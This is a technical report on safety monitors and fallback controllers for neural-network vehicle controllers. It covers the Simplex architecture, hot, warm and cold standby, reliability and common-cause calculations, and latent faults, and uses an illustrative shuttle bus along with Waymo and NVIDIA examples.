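# Safety monitors and fallback controllers for learned controllers: always running or switched in on demand

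## What do a monitor and a fallback controller do, and what does it mean to keep them running?

A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle. Engineers often add two parts to guard against its mistakes. A monitor checks whether the state of the system, or the commands that the learned controller issues, are acceptable. When they are not, a fallback controller, which is simpler or more thoroughly verified, takes over. Its commands reach the actuators (brakes, motors, steering) through a switch, some communication links and an interface on the actuator itself. This report calls that equipment the handover path. It can break, though diagrams tend to show it as a single arrow.

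The arrangement, often called run-time assurance, predates its use with neural networks, and the monitored controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system for avoiding ground collisions then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

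A demand is an occasion when the system needs the safeguard to prevent harm. Demands may be years apart, so designers must choose which parts run all the time and which stay on standby, and they need a way to know that the standby parts still work.

### Why the learned controller needs a guard

An alternative to using a monitor and fallback controller is to prove the learned controller safe before anyone uses it, which is difficult. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, still scales badly to large learned components. It also requires a full specification, and nobody can write down everything that counts as a correct response to a street scene. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture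 to Enhance Safety*, add that neural networks err on inputs unlike their training data, that attackers can fool them with small changes to an image, and that the hardware that speeds them up responds quickly on average but has unpredictable worst-case response times.

With a monitor and a fallback in place, engineers can show that the system is safe mostly by verifying these simpler parts. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work does not grow as the primary controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it each time they change that controller. The same tutorial warns against treating this as a reason to install a primary controller that nobody has any confidence in. A poor learned controller makes the safeguard step in more often, and the safeguard could fail each time.

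Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program that has a slow routine engineers can verify and a fast one they can't. They run the fast routine under a timer, forbid it to add, delete or alter items, and check that its output is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow routine sorts the items instead. The combination always sorts correctly, whatever the fast routine does.

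Control is harder than sorting because there is often no way to check whether a single command is correct. Sha instead uses an easier test, whether the system would still be within its stability margin after carrying out the command. A command that might take the system outside the margin is unacceptable, and any other is accepted without proof that it is correct. He cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had by then been in service for over 25 years.

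### One control cycle

Sha's design, the Simplex architecture, began as a way to replace software in plants that had to keep running. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart must keep upright. They invited audience members to put bugs into the control software while it ran, and reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha generalised the design in a 2001 article. According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides summarising that article, Sha already listed neural networks among the hard-to-verify techniques that the high-performance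 side could use.

The calculations from here on use illustrative figures for an invented shuttle bus, which travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) under a learned controller. Its monitor checks 10 times a second, and its fallback controller brakes to a stop. A demand arises once per 10,000 operating hours. Once per 100,000 hours, the monitor develops a dangerous fault, meaning it can't trigger the fallback. At 12 hours of service a day, a demand arises about every 2.3 years and a dangerous monitor fault about every 23 years.

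Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, sets out the full Simplex loop. Carried over to the shuttle, one cycle takes a tenth of a second:

1. Sensors measure the vehicle and part of its surroundings.
2. A modelling component turns the measurements into an estimate of the state, including speed and distance to the nearest obstacle.
3. The learned controller and the fallback controller each compute a command from that estimate. One may be "hold 15 m/s" while the other is "brake".
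4. Decision logic tests whether the fallback could still keep the shuttle safe, with some margin to spare. If it could, the learned controller's command goes through; if not, the fallback's does.
5. The chosen command goes to the actuators. A copy goes back to the model, which uses it to predict the next state.

The monitor in this loop consists of the modelling component and the decision logic. Both controllers compute in every cycle, but the actuators receive only one command. Other designs leave the fallback off or partly running until it is needed. A safety filter adjusts each command only as much as safety requires, rather than switching entirely from one controller to the other.

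### Safe now, and still recoverable

The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment. Each rule is a function φ of the state *x*, and *x* belongs to the safe set when φ(*x*) ≥ 0 for every rule. For a shuttle approaching a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, the rule is that *d* stays above zero.

That is a weak test. Half a metre from a wall at 15 m/s, the shuttle has touched nothing and is in the safe set, and it will hit the wall in about a thirtieth of a second. The set that matters for switching is the smaller recoverable set: the states from which the fallback controller can keep the system in the safe set from then on. With a braking deceleration *a*, a vehicle at speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so the recoverable set is

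*d* > *v*²/(2*a*).

If the shuttle brakes at 5 m/s², the boundary at 15 m/s lies 22.5 m from the obstacle. (Readers who go on to Hobbs and colleagues should know that their "safe set" is this smaller set, and that they call the larger one the constraint set.)

The recoverable set depends on the fallback controller and the vehicle. A fallback that could also steer around the obstacle would have a larger set. A wet road shrinks the set, and a monitor that still uses 5 m/s² will place the boundary too close to the obstacle.

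Few systems have a boundary as simple as a stopping distance. In Sha's method, as Foo summarises it, the limits on the system form the flat faces of a region in the space of possible states. Inside that region, the designer looks for the largest ellipsoid in which the fallback can keep the state while moving it towards the target. The designer does this using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the controller settles the system. Control switches to the fallback at the ellipsoid's surface, because waiting until the state reaches the outer faces would leave too little room to recover. A takeover succeeds only if control passes while the state is still admissible, the fallback can control the system after the switch, and the path that follows stays within the limits and leads to the target.

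Some hazards are harder to express as equations. For a small rover, Nesti and colleagues instead used a safety envelope, a rule that limits the rover's speed or how close it can get to obstacles. A safety envelope is easier to build but lacks the guarantee that a Lyapunov calculation gives when its model is right.

The monitor also relies on an estimate of the state, so the switching line needs a margin for error. In one of Crenshaw's examples, a model car's position must be known to within 0.25 m. The simple controller must keep the car 0.5 m from the wall, and the complex controller must keep it 0.75 m away. The extra 0.25 m covers the permitted position error, so a car that appears to be 0.75 m from the wall is actually at least 0.5 m away.

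### Running is not the same as exercised

The monitor, the fallback controller and the handover path can each be in a different condition, as the shuttle shows, so "on" or "off" does not fully describe a safeguard.

| Part | Off | Partly running | Fully running | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | No power | Reads sensors, computes no verdict | Computes a verdict that has no effect | Its verdict selects the command |
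| Fallback controller | Program not loaded | Loaded, computes no commands | Computes braking commands that go unused | Its commands work the brakes |
| Handover path | Switch and links unpowered | Links carry status messages only | Links carry braking commands, which the brake interface ignores | Brake interface applies the fallback's commands |

The 1995 Simplex report describes an early case of a software unit running without being in control. When a new unit is to replace an old one, it first receives live data and computes, while its output is "monitored but not used". Once that output has settled, the system turns off the old unit's output and turns on the new one's. The waiting period can expose a unit that computes nonsense, but it can't show whether the final switch will work. That may be tolerable in a planned upgrade, because when several units change over together, Sha and colleagues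 allow the system to return to the old ones if any switch fails. In an emergency, returning to the old unit would mean returning to the controller that the monitor has just rejected.

To exercise a part is to make it perform its function, so that a fault in it would show. Suppose the shuttle's fallback computes a braking command ten times a second, all day, but its cable to the brake unit has a corroded connector. The processor works and the logs contain good braking commands, but none of them would reach the brakes. Until something uses the cable, the corrosion is a latent fault, meaning one that is present but unnoticed.

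A monitor can also run without being exercised. The shuttle's monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour, or 360 million between one demand and the next. Nearly all of them should return "acceptable", so a monitor stuck on "acceptable" would leave almost the same record.

The layout determines how much of the handover path ordinary driving tests. In the 1995 design, a safety unit handles an application's communication with the rest of the system, perhaps including its input and output devices. If the shuttle's learned controller had to send its brake commands through such a unit, every normal stop would test the last part of the path, but not the switch to the fallback's command. If each controller had its own cable to the brake unit, normal driving would test only the learned controller's cable.

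### How protection fails on a demand

The safeguard may not work when it is needed because its monitor has failed, its fallback has crashed, or its handover path is broken. Sha wants designers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component works despite every fault the design assumes. Failure of a shared power supply can defeat both aims if the designers did not include it among those faults.

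A working monitor may still fail to recognise a danger. Crenshaw notes that Simplex protects only against violations of properties the system can observe, and that the early pendulum would have failed if a sensor had been corrupted. The shuttle's monitor, however reliably it runs, cannot respond to a pedestrian its sensors do not detect.

The monitor can also detect a problem too late. The shuttle travels 1.5 m between checks, and then the command still has to pass through the switch and pressure has to build in the brakes. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the safety functions in two isolated domains on one chip. They warn that designers must measure the delay of the two working together, because it can destabilize the system.

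Even if the takeover is prompt, the fallback manoeuvre can be wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha observe in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a system responds, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. A shuttle with a damaged brake needs more than the 22.5 m its monitor allows for stopping. Stopping can also be the wrong choice when the brakes work perfectly, for example on a railway crossing.

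The opposite error is a false alarm, an intervention when none was needed. If the shuttle's monitor raised a false alarm once in every million checks, the bus would brake unnecessarily about every 28 hours, or about 360 times for each real demand. Standing passengers can fall, and a following car may not stop in time. A wider margin around the recoverable set gives the fallback more room but also causes more of these stops.

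### The harm rate

By definition, a demand that the safeguard fails to meet ends in harm. The harm rate is therefore

harm rate = demand rate × P(dead or unrecognised or late or wrong, on a demand).

The four failures can be taken in order. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the safeguard is dead, *p*₂ the probability that a live one misses the danger, *p*₃ the probability that it acts too late after recognising the danger, and *p*₄ the probability that a timely manoeuvre is wrong. The probability of failure on a demand is then

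1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄).

If each of the four is 1%, the result is 3.9%, and the shuttle's harm rate falls from one event per 10,000 hours without a safeguard to about one per 250,000 hours with one. Reducing one of the four to zero would still leave nearly 3%, so even a very good monitor cannot make up for an unreliable switch.

The formula is exact only if each probability is measured over actual demands, and the failures may be correlated with one another and with whatever caused the demand. Suppose fog covers 5% of the shuttle's driving hours but produces half of its demands, and the monitor misses 1% of dangers in clear weather and 20% in fog. The monitor's miss rate is then about 2% averaged over driving hours, but 10.5% averaged over demands. A camera shared by the learned controller and the monitor creates the same kind of correlation, because dirt on the lens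 can lead the controller into danger and also hide that danger from the monitor.

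## Which backup arrangements are in use?

The easiest failure for a backup to cover is silence, when the computer running the learned controller crashes or loses power and its commands stop arriving. To detect this, the backup only needs to monitor a heartbeat, a short message that a healthy computer sends in every cycle. Wrong commands are harder to catch. A command that would steer the shuttle into a parked van can arrive on time and in the right format while the heartbeats continue. Catching it requires an independent check of the command itself, which only some arrangements provide.

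### Cold, warm and hot standby

A cold standby stays off until the primary stops responding. The system then has to power up the backup, load its program, connect it to the sensors and estimate the vehicle's state from scratch. While off, the backup uses no power and does not need to be kept synchronised, but the vehicle has no working controller during start-up. If start-up took 20 seconds, the shuttle would travel 300 m at 15 m/s before the first braking command. A cold standby suits equipment that can safely do nothing for a while, such as a pump that refills a large tank.

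A warm standby has its program loaded and receives regular snapshots of the primary's state (position, speed and tracked objects). With one snapshot a second, the backup's position data can be 15 m out of date when it takes over, and it has to catch up before its commands are usable. Snapshots also copy the primary's mistakes, so if the primary has lost track of a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the snapshot too.

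A hot standby takes in the same sensor data as the primary and computes a command in every cycle, which the actuators ignore. It needs the same clock and operating mode as the primary. Many controllers keep a running sum of past errors to remove a steady offset. In a standby, whose commands have no effect, the error may never shrink, so the sum keeps growing and the standby could brake far too hard at takeover. Designers prevent this by feeding the standby the command that the actuators received. With a hot standby, a second computer draws power, produces heat and wears for the whole life of the vehicle.

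All three can cover a silent primary. None of them can cover a wrong output unless a monitor recognises it and forces the takeover.

### Checking pairs, shared work and votes

In a command and checking pair, one channel drives the actuators while a second calculates what the commands should be. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, the pair disconnects itself. Both channels must use sensor readings from nearly the same moment, or the results from a healthy pair will differ too much whenever the shuttle brakes hard. The comparison doesn't show which channel is at fault, so the whole pair stops sending commands and its function is lost. That can be acceptable on the shuttle if the brake unit applies the brakes when commands stop. An aircraft that has to keep flying needs a second pair ready to take over, for a total of four computers.

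The checking channel can be much simpler than the command channel, as it is in Simplex. A simple checker is cheaper and less likely to make the same errors as the command channel, but it lets through any wrong command that passes its test.

Two channels can also share the work. Each of the shuttle's computers might process half the cameras, with both contributing to one picture of the road. Their division of tasks must stay coordinated at all times, and each needs enough spare capacity to stop the shuttle alone. Because both do useful work, the failure is apparent immediately if either computer crashes. However, ordinary driving does not test the switch from two computers to one. This arrangement tolerates a channel that stops producing output but not one that produces wrong output, because, as with a checking pair, a disagreement does not show which channel is wrong.

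Three channels with a vote can tolerate the failure of one channel, whether its output is wrong or missing. The voter takes the majority answer or, for a number such as brake pressure, the middle value, so the failure changes the result little and no takeover is necessary. After that first failure, the two remaining channels can only check each other. This arrangement needs three computers, tight synchronisation and a very reliable voter.

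Voting also works only if correct channels give nearly the same answer, and in driving they may not. For example, three planners might each choose a safe way to avoid an obstacle. One swerves left and one swerves right, both without braking, while the third stays in its lane and brakes hard. If the vote takes the middle value of each command, the shuttle steers straight ahead without braking and hits the obstacle at full speed. Designers can avoid this by voting on whole plans, or on facts such as whether the lane is clear.

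### Mean life and short missions

The standard measure for comparing a cold spare with a hot one is mean life, the average time until a unit and its spare can no longer do their job. Suppose each unit fails at a constant rate *λ*, so it lasts 1/*λ* hours on average, and a takeover succeeds with probability *c*.

With a cold spare, the first unit lasts 1/*λ* on average. With probability *c* the spare then starts, as good as new, and adds another 1/*λ*:

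mean life (cold) = 1/*λ* + *c*/*λ* = (1 + *c*)/*λ*.

With a hot spare, both units run and either can fail, so the first failure comes at rate 2*λ*, after 1/(2*λ*) on average. With probability *c* the survivor carries on. A constant failure rate means that its age makes no difference, so it lasts another 1/*λ*:

mean life (hot) = 1/(2*λ*) + *c*/*λ* = (1 + 2*c*)/(2*λ*).

Suppose each of the shuttle's computers fails on average once per 10,000 hours (*λ* = 10⁻⁴ per hour) and *c* is 0.99. The mean life is 10,000 hours for a single computer, 14,900 with the hot spare and 19,900 with the cold one, which makes the cold spare look about a third better than the hot one. Even a cold spare that started only half the time (*c* = 0.5) would match a perfect hot spare (*c* = 1), with a mean life of 15,000 hours.

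Passengers care about something else, the chance of losing both computers during one shift. Take a 10-hour shift that begins with both in working order. A given computer fails during the shift with probability *λt* = 10⁻³, and the pair can then be lost in two ways:

- The takeover fails, with probability *λt*(1 − *c*) = 10⁻⁵.
- Both computers fail, with probability (*λt*)² = 10⁻⁶ if the spare is hot. If it is cold the figure is (*λt*)²/2 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, because the spare can fail only in whatever part of the shift remains after it starts.

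Failed takeovers are therefore 10 to 20 times as likely as double failures, and the large difference in mean life between hot and cold spares almost disappears. Of the two pairs with a mean life of 15,000 hours, the one with the unreliable cold spare fails in 500 shifts out of a million, and the one with the perfect hot spare in 1 out of a million. Raising *c* from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than 1% to either mean life but makes failure during a shift five to seven times less likely.

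The hot formula counts the first failure in either unit as one that the system may mishandle. This fits two channels that share the work, and it doubles their risk of a failed takeover to 2 × 10⁻⁵. In a plain hot standby, only the failure of the unit in control requires a takeover, so the mean life is (2 + *c*)/(2*λ*), or 14,950 hours, which is almost the same.

| Arrangement | One silent unit | One wrong output | Mean life (hours) | Chance of losing the function in 10 hours |
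|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single unit | Function lost | Reaches the actuators | 10,000 | 10⁻³ |
| Cold spare | Spare starts | Reaches the actuators | 19,900 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hot spare | Spare takes over | Reaches the actuators | 14,950 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Command and checking pair | Function lost | Pair disconnects | 5,000 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Two channels sharing the work | Survivor carries on | Reaches the actuators | 14,900 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
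| Three channels with a vote | Vote continues | Outvoted | 8,300 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The table uses the same *λ* and *c* and assumes that comparators and voters never fail. Its last row shows most clearly why mean life is a poor measure. Three voting channels last until two have failed, which takes 1/(3*λ*) + 1/(2*λ*) = 5/(6*λ*) on average, less than a single computer lasts. But over one shift they are more than 300 times as reliable as that computer. The checking pair fails most often, but it fails by going silent, and it is the only two-unit arrangement in the table that blocks a wrong output.

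*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, gives the usual target for self-driving vehicles as no more than one fatal failure in 10⁷ to 10⁸ hours of driving. The shuttle's cold or hot pair loses both computers about once per million hours, at least ten times as often as the target allows, though many of those losses would hurt nobody. The framework also uses a statistical rule of thumb that a fleet must drive about 3*N* hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that failures come no more than once in *N* hours. By the same rule, engineers need about 300 successful takeovers in a row to support *c* = 0.99, and about 3,000 to support *c* = 0.999. Those takeovers must also resemble real ones, because planned handovers on a quiet test track reveal little about a handover from an overheating computer.

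All of this rests on assumptions that favour the backup. The first is that units fail independently and at a constant rate. The second is that both units work at the start of the shift, which somebody has to check. The third is that a cold spare does not deteriorate while it waits and takes over as reliably as a hot one, although it has far more to do when it takes over.

The assumption that failures are random fits a learned controller worst. A computer's power supply can fail on any stretch of road, but a neural network mistakes a white lorry for open sky because of what is in the image, and an exact copy on a second computer will make the same mistake with the same image. Such errors also have no fixed rate per hour, because the rate depends on where the shuttle goes and can change overnight with a new bus route. The formulas describe how well a spare covers failures of the hardware that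 runs the learned controller, but they do not count any protection against errors in what the controller has learned.

### Failures that take out both channels

A common-cause failure is one cause that disables the primary and its backup together. Water gets into the compartment that holds both computers, or a technician makes the same wiring mistake twice. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put this into the calculation. It divides each unit's failure rate into an independent part, (1 − *β*)*λ*, and a shared part, *βλ*, which takes out every channel at once. For a hot pair, the chance that both fail within time *t* becomes roughly

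((1 − *β*)*λt*)² + *βλt*.

If 2% of the shuttle's computer failures have a shared cause (*β* = 0.02), the second term is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per shift. That is 20 times the chance of two independent failures and twice the chance of a failed takeover. Adding a third computer would not reduce this term, since *βλt* is the same for three channels as for two. Separate power supplies, cooling and locations in the vehicle would reduce it by lowering *β*.

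The model is crude because it cannot represent a cause that disables only two of three channels. Designers also rarely have enough double failures on record to measure *β* for their own system, so they tend to estimate it.

Design errors are worse, because if two channels run identical software on identical inputs, an input that triggers a bug in one triggers it in the other, and *β* for that bug is close to 1. The Ariane 501 rocket was lost in 1996 after its active and backup guidance units, which ran the same software, shut down because of the same error. Voting among three identical channels doesn't help, because all three give the same wrong answer. Identical copies do help against bugs that depend on timing or on how long a program has been running, because the copies are seldom in exactly the same state.

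Using different software lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because two networks trained separately on the same recordings probably both have gaps where the recordings do.

### Waymo's backup computers

In its safety report, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo (2020) describes a secondary computer that is "always running in the background" and brings the vehicle to a safe stop if it detects that the primary has failed. This computer is at least a warm standby. It would be a hot standby if it computed a stopping path in every cycle, but Waymo does not specify whether it does. Its task is also smaller than the primary's because it only has to stop the vehicle, not complete the trip.

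Much of the redundancy in that design is in the handover path. Control messages can travel over two separate data buses, so the vehicle can still pull over if one bus or connector fails. The shuttle with the corroded connector, described earlier, had no second route. The steering has two motor drives, each with its own controller and power supply. A full second braking system can stop the vehicle, and two independent power sources feed the critical systems.

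Waymo also describes two inertial measurement systems that track the vehicle's motion, check each other, and take over from each other after a fault. A disagreement between the two doesn't show which is wrong, but the system also has data from wheel speeds, maps, laser and radar to help resolve it. The vehicles also carry independent collision avoidance systems that constantly scan the road just ahead and behind, and slow or stop the vehicle if the primary driving system misses an object or fails to respond to it. These serve as a monitor and a fallback controller for wrong outputs from the primary system, while the secondary computer takes over if the primary breaks down.

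*A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the onboard computing in Waymo's newer design to "two independent engines", which normally operate as one unit "running full parallel workloads". If one has a fault, the other takes over "seamlessly". Each computer may do all the work, which would make the arrangement a hot standby, or the two may divide it. Either way, both computers work during ordinary driving, so a crash in one should be apparent immediately. Waymo gives no takeover time or failure rate, and does not specify whether the remaining computer completes the trip or only stops the car.

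It also does not mention comparing the two computers' outputs. If both run the same trained models on the same sensor data, the second computer protects against a broken chip but not against a bad decision. Separate collision avoidance, if the vehicle still has it, could protect against a bad decision. Waymo connects its computers to the vehicle's own liquid cooling system, but it is unclear whether both depend on one pump. If they do, a pump failure could disable both.

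Even a small chance of failure matters in a fleet as large as Waymo's, which SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026) puts at about 4,000 vehicles in 11 American cities. If 4,000 of the example shuttles, each with a hot spare, worked one 10-hour shift a day, one of them would lose both computers about every 23 days. This estimate uses the invented failure rates from the shuttle example, and Waymo has published none of its own in these documents.

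### A conventional stack beside a learned one

The chip maker NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz have put two driving programs into one production car, the CLA. According to NVIDIA, the core driving is done by an end-to-end AI stack, a learned controller that goes from sensor data to driving decisions. A parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. In the classical approach, separate components detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, so engineers can trace a decision back through the steps. NVIDIA says in its safety report that this older approach uses several neural networks for perception, so the two stacks may share some weaknesses.

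In a keynote transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang said that the learned and classical stacks run at once, "mirroring each other", and a "policy and safety evaluator" selects which one drives. The learned stack drives if the evaluator is confident that it can handle the situation, and otherwise the classical stack takes over. Huang said the second stack took about six or seven years to build, which gives an idea of how much more work it takes to build a truly different stack than to run a second copy of the same program.

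This arrangement is close to Simplex but uses a different test for switching. Sha's monitor switches while the fallback controller can still recover the system, whereas Huang's evaluator, as he described it, switches when confidence in the learned stack is low. These tests can give different results because a learned controller can be wrong with high confidence, or have low confidence in a situation that the classical stack handles no better. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes the classical stack as keeping the vehicle within safe boundaries, which could also mean that it limits the learned stack's commands without taking over completely. The public descriptions don't settle which interpretation is correct.

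For now the last fallback is the driver. The CLA's system is at Level 2, where a person must supervise all the time. NVIDIA requires a Level 2 system to hand control back to the driver after a failure, whereas a Level 3 or 4 system must keep operating until it reaches a safe state. Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* describes an hour's drive through San Francisco in another Mercedes, an electric GLC, on a trip that Mercedes paid for. The reporter intervened twice, once when the car pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped bus and had no room to get back in, and once when it stopped for a stop sign that did not exist. Someone in the driver's seat cannot tell which software made either decision, but any safeguards that were running did not prevent them.

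The partners also plan a robotaxi version of the S-Class with no driver to rely on. IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026) lists its planned protections: redundant computers in case a processor fails, several kinds of sensor, and the classical stack running in parallel with the learned one. The companies' announcement of a later extension to the partnership contains no independent safety results, according to Market Business News' *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*.

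NVIDIA's safety report lists outside checks on parts of its system and is more specific than Huang's statement to his audience that every line of code was safety certified. The German testing company TÜV SÜD certified the operating system to ASIL D, the strictest of four levels in the car industry's functional safety standard. It assessed the Orin chip as meeting ASIL D for systematic errors, which are mistakes in design, but only ASIL B for managing random faults. TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems.

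Huang also said that Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had rated the CLA the world's safest car. Kani reports that the CLA performed best of the 49 models Euro NCAP tested in 2025. Those tests cover crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping. Topan and colleagues report that TÜV Rheinland assessed the Level 4 system's safety management planning and testing strategy, which is a check on how NVIDIA intends to demonstrate safety. The companies do not describe any of these assessments as measuring how often control passes successfully from the learned stack to the classical one.

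## How long can a fault in an idle safeguard stay hidden?

The comparison of spares assumed that both computers work when the shift starts. That assumption is risky for a safeguard that last acted two years ago. How long a fault stays hidden depends on the type of fault.

### A failed part, an untried path, an outdated assumption

A component can fail, like the shuttle's corroded brake connector. The connector stopped working at some unknown time, and anyone who tries to use it will discover the fault. Human error can have the same effect. If a technician bypasses the shuttle's monitor to work on the brakes and forgets to remove the bypass, the monitor is as useless as a broken one. A realistic test would reveal the bypass.

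A software error can stay hidden in code that has never run. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) note in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook for the Norwegian oil industry, that such a fault exists from when someone writes the incorrect code until a test or a malfunction exposes it. If the shuttle's fallback divides by the distance to the kerb, it could run for years and then crash the first time a wheel touches the kerb, when the distance is zero. A software error can also combine with a hardware fault, as on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 in 2005, when a software error brought back into use an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier.

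An assumption can also go out of date while every part works and the code is correct. Suppose the operator fits the shuttle with a heavier battery, and its braking deceleration falls from 5 to 4 m/s². The shuttle now needs 28.1 m to stop from 15 m/s, but its monitor still triggers only when the obstacle is 22.5 m away. The monitor and fallback both work as designed, yet the shuttle hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). Moving a camera or fitting different tyres could also make the safeguard's assumptions wrong.

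Replacing the learned controller can also make an old assumption wrong. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) prove their fallback safe only for a certain set of states, and extend the proof during operation to the states that the current learned controller tries to enter. A new learned controller that behaves differently will steer toward states outside the proven set, and the switching logic will override it, so the change shows up as extra takeovers. A team that tested its fallback only in situations the old controller produced has no such protection. Maderbacher and colleagues add that many papers on Simplex assume a verified fallback. Their proof also depends on a model of the machine, which a heavier battery would make wrong.

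### When damage makes the fallback wrong

RSimplex, the extension of Simplex by Wang and colleagues, addresses changes in the machine. It describes the machine's motion as

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu* + *f*(*x*, *t*),

where *x* is the state, *u* is the command, and *A* and *B* come from the designer's model. The last term, *f*, is everything the model leaves out. It is small in a healthy machine and grows with damage. For example, damage to the wheels of the cart under an inverted pendulum increases friction, and the original fallback's calculations used the old friction value.

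RSimplex adds an uncertainty monitor, which compares how the machine moves with how the model predicts it should move under the same commands. The monitor smooths the difference with a filter to estimate *f*. The fallback takes over if this estimate exceeds the largest value a healthy machine could produce, or if the state is about to leave the region where the fallback can recover. The fallback then uses an estimate of *f* to correct its commands, so the damaged machine moves almost like the healthy model. The designers shrink the recovery region slightly to allow for the remaining difference.

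Wang and colleagues tested the design in simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion. In 5,000 runs with damage at different moments, the uncertainty monitor detected the damage within 0.2 seconds 99.9% of the time. It missed a disturbance that oscillated 150 times a second because the filter smoothed it out. In such a case, the second rule still triggers a takeover, but later, when the state reaches the edge of the region. The uncertainty monitor also did not react when the main controller issued random commands, because the aircraft responded to them as the model predicted. The second rule caught that fault about 0.3 seconds after it began.

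In effect, RSimplex uses ordinary operation to check an assumption that the idle fallback depends on. It can check only what ordinary operation reveals, so a shuttle that brakes gently all week provides little evidence about hard braking. The proofs also assume that the sensors and actuators work and that the designer knows an upper limit on how far damage can change the dynamics. They might therefore cover a dragging wheel, but they would not cover a failed brake actuator.

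### The average chance of a dead safeguard

Component failures are the easiest latent faults to calculate. Let *λ* be the rate at which the shuttle's monitor develops a dangerous fault, 10⁻⁵ per hour, and suppose a mechanic runs a full test every *T* hours and repairs anything it finds. If the monitor worked at the last test, the probability that it is dead *t* hours later is

1 − e^(−*λt*),

which is close to *λt* when *λt* is small. A demand can come at any point between two tests, so the useful figure is the average over the interval:

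(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−*λt*)) d*t* = 1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*))/(*λT*) ≈ *λT*/2.

The approximation holds because a fault is about equally likely to start at any point in the interval between tests, so it stays hidden for *T*/2 hours on average before the next test. Multiplying the number of faults per hour by this average duration gives the share of time that the monitor is not working.

With a test every 1,000 hours, *λT*/2 is 0.005 and the exact value is 0.00498. The approximation becomes inaccurate for long intervals. If nobody tested the monitor for 100,000 hours, *λT*/2 would be 0.5, but the true average would be 0.37. At a million hours, *λT*/2 would be 5, which is impossible for a probability.

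Safety engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand, or PFDavg. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that it is also the average share of time that the safeguard is out of action. For the shuttle that is 5 hours in every 1,000, but the hours are spread very unevenly. In about 99 intervals out of 100 the monitor is never out of action, and in the remaining one it is out of action for around 500 hours, or six weeks of service. A single bus has a dangerous monitor fault only about once every 23 years, so a few years of tests that find no fault are weak evidence that *λ* is as low as the manufacturer claims.

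The probability rises from almost zero after each test to 0.01, twice the average, just before the next one. Hauge and colleagues warn that a system can therefore meet its target on average but exceed it at the peak. This matters if the safeguard is needed mostly late in the interval, for instance when the mechanic always tests the bus just after the icy weeks instead of just before them.

Common-cause failures limit the benefit of a second monitor, as they do with the paired computers. If two monitors failed independently and the mechanic tested them together, the average chance that both had failed would be (*λT*)²/3, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. If 2% of faults were shared (*β* = 0.02), they would add 0.02 × *λT*/2, or 10⁻⁴.

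### Self-tests that find only some faults

Many safeguards test themselves. The shuttle's monitor could check its memory, compare its clock with another and confirm that sensor readings are arriving, all many times a second. Diagnostic coverage, written DC, is the share of the safeguard's own dangerous faults that such automatic tests find. The rest wait for the full test, so

P(dead) ≈ (1 − DC) × *λT*/2 + DC × *λ* × *R*,

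where *R* is the time from a detected fault until the bus has stopped safely or a mechanic has repaired the monitor.

With 90% coverage and a full test every 1,000 hours, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁴. The second is tiny if the bus stops within a minute of a failed self-test. If the self-test only lights a warning lamp and the bus stays in service for another 100 hours, the second term is 9 × 10⁻⁴, which is more than the undetected faults contribute. Hauge and colleagues also distinguish faults that shut the system down automatically from faults that only raise an alarm.

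Multiplying each probability by the demand rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour gives the harm rate from a dead monitor, assuming that detected faults stop the bus at once:

| Testing | Chance that the monitor is dead | Harm rate per hour | Harm in a fleet of 4,000 shuttles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test every 1,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | About 9 events a year |
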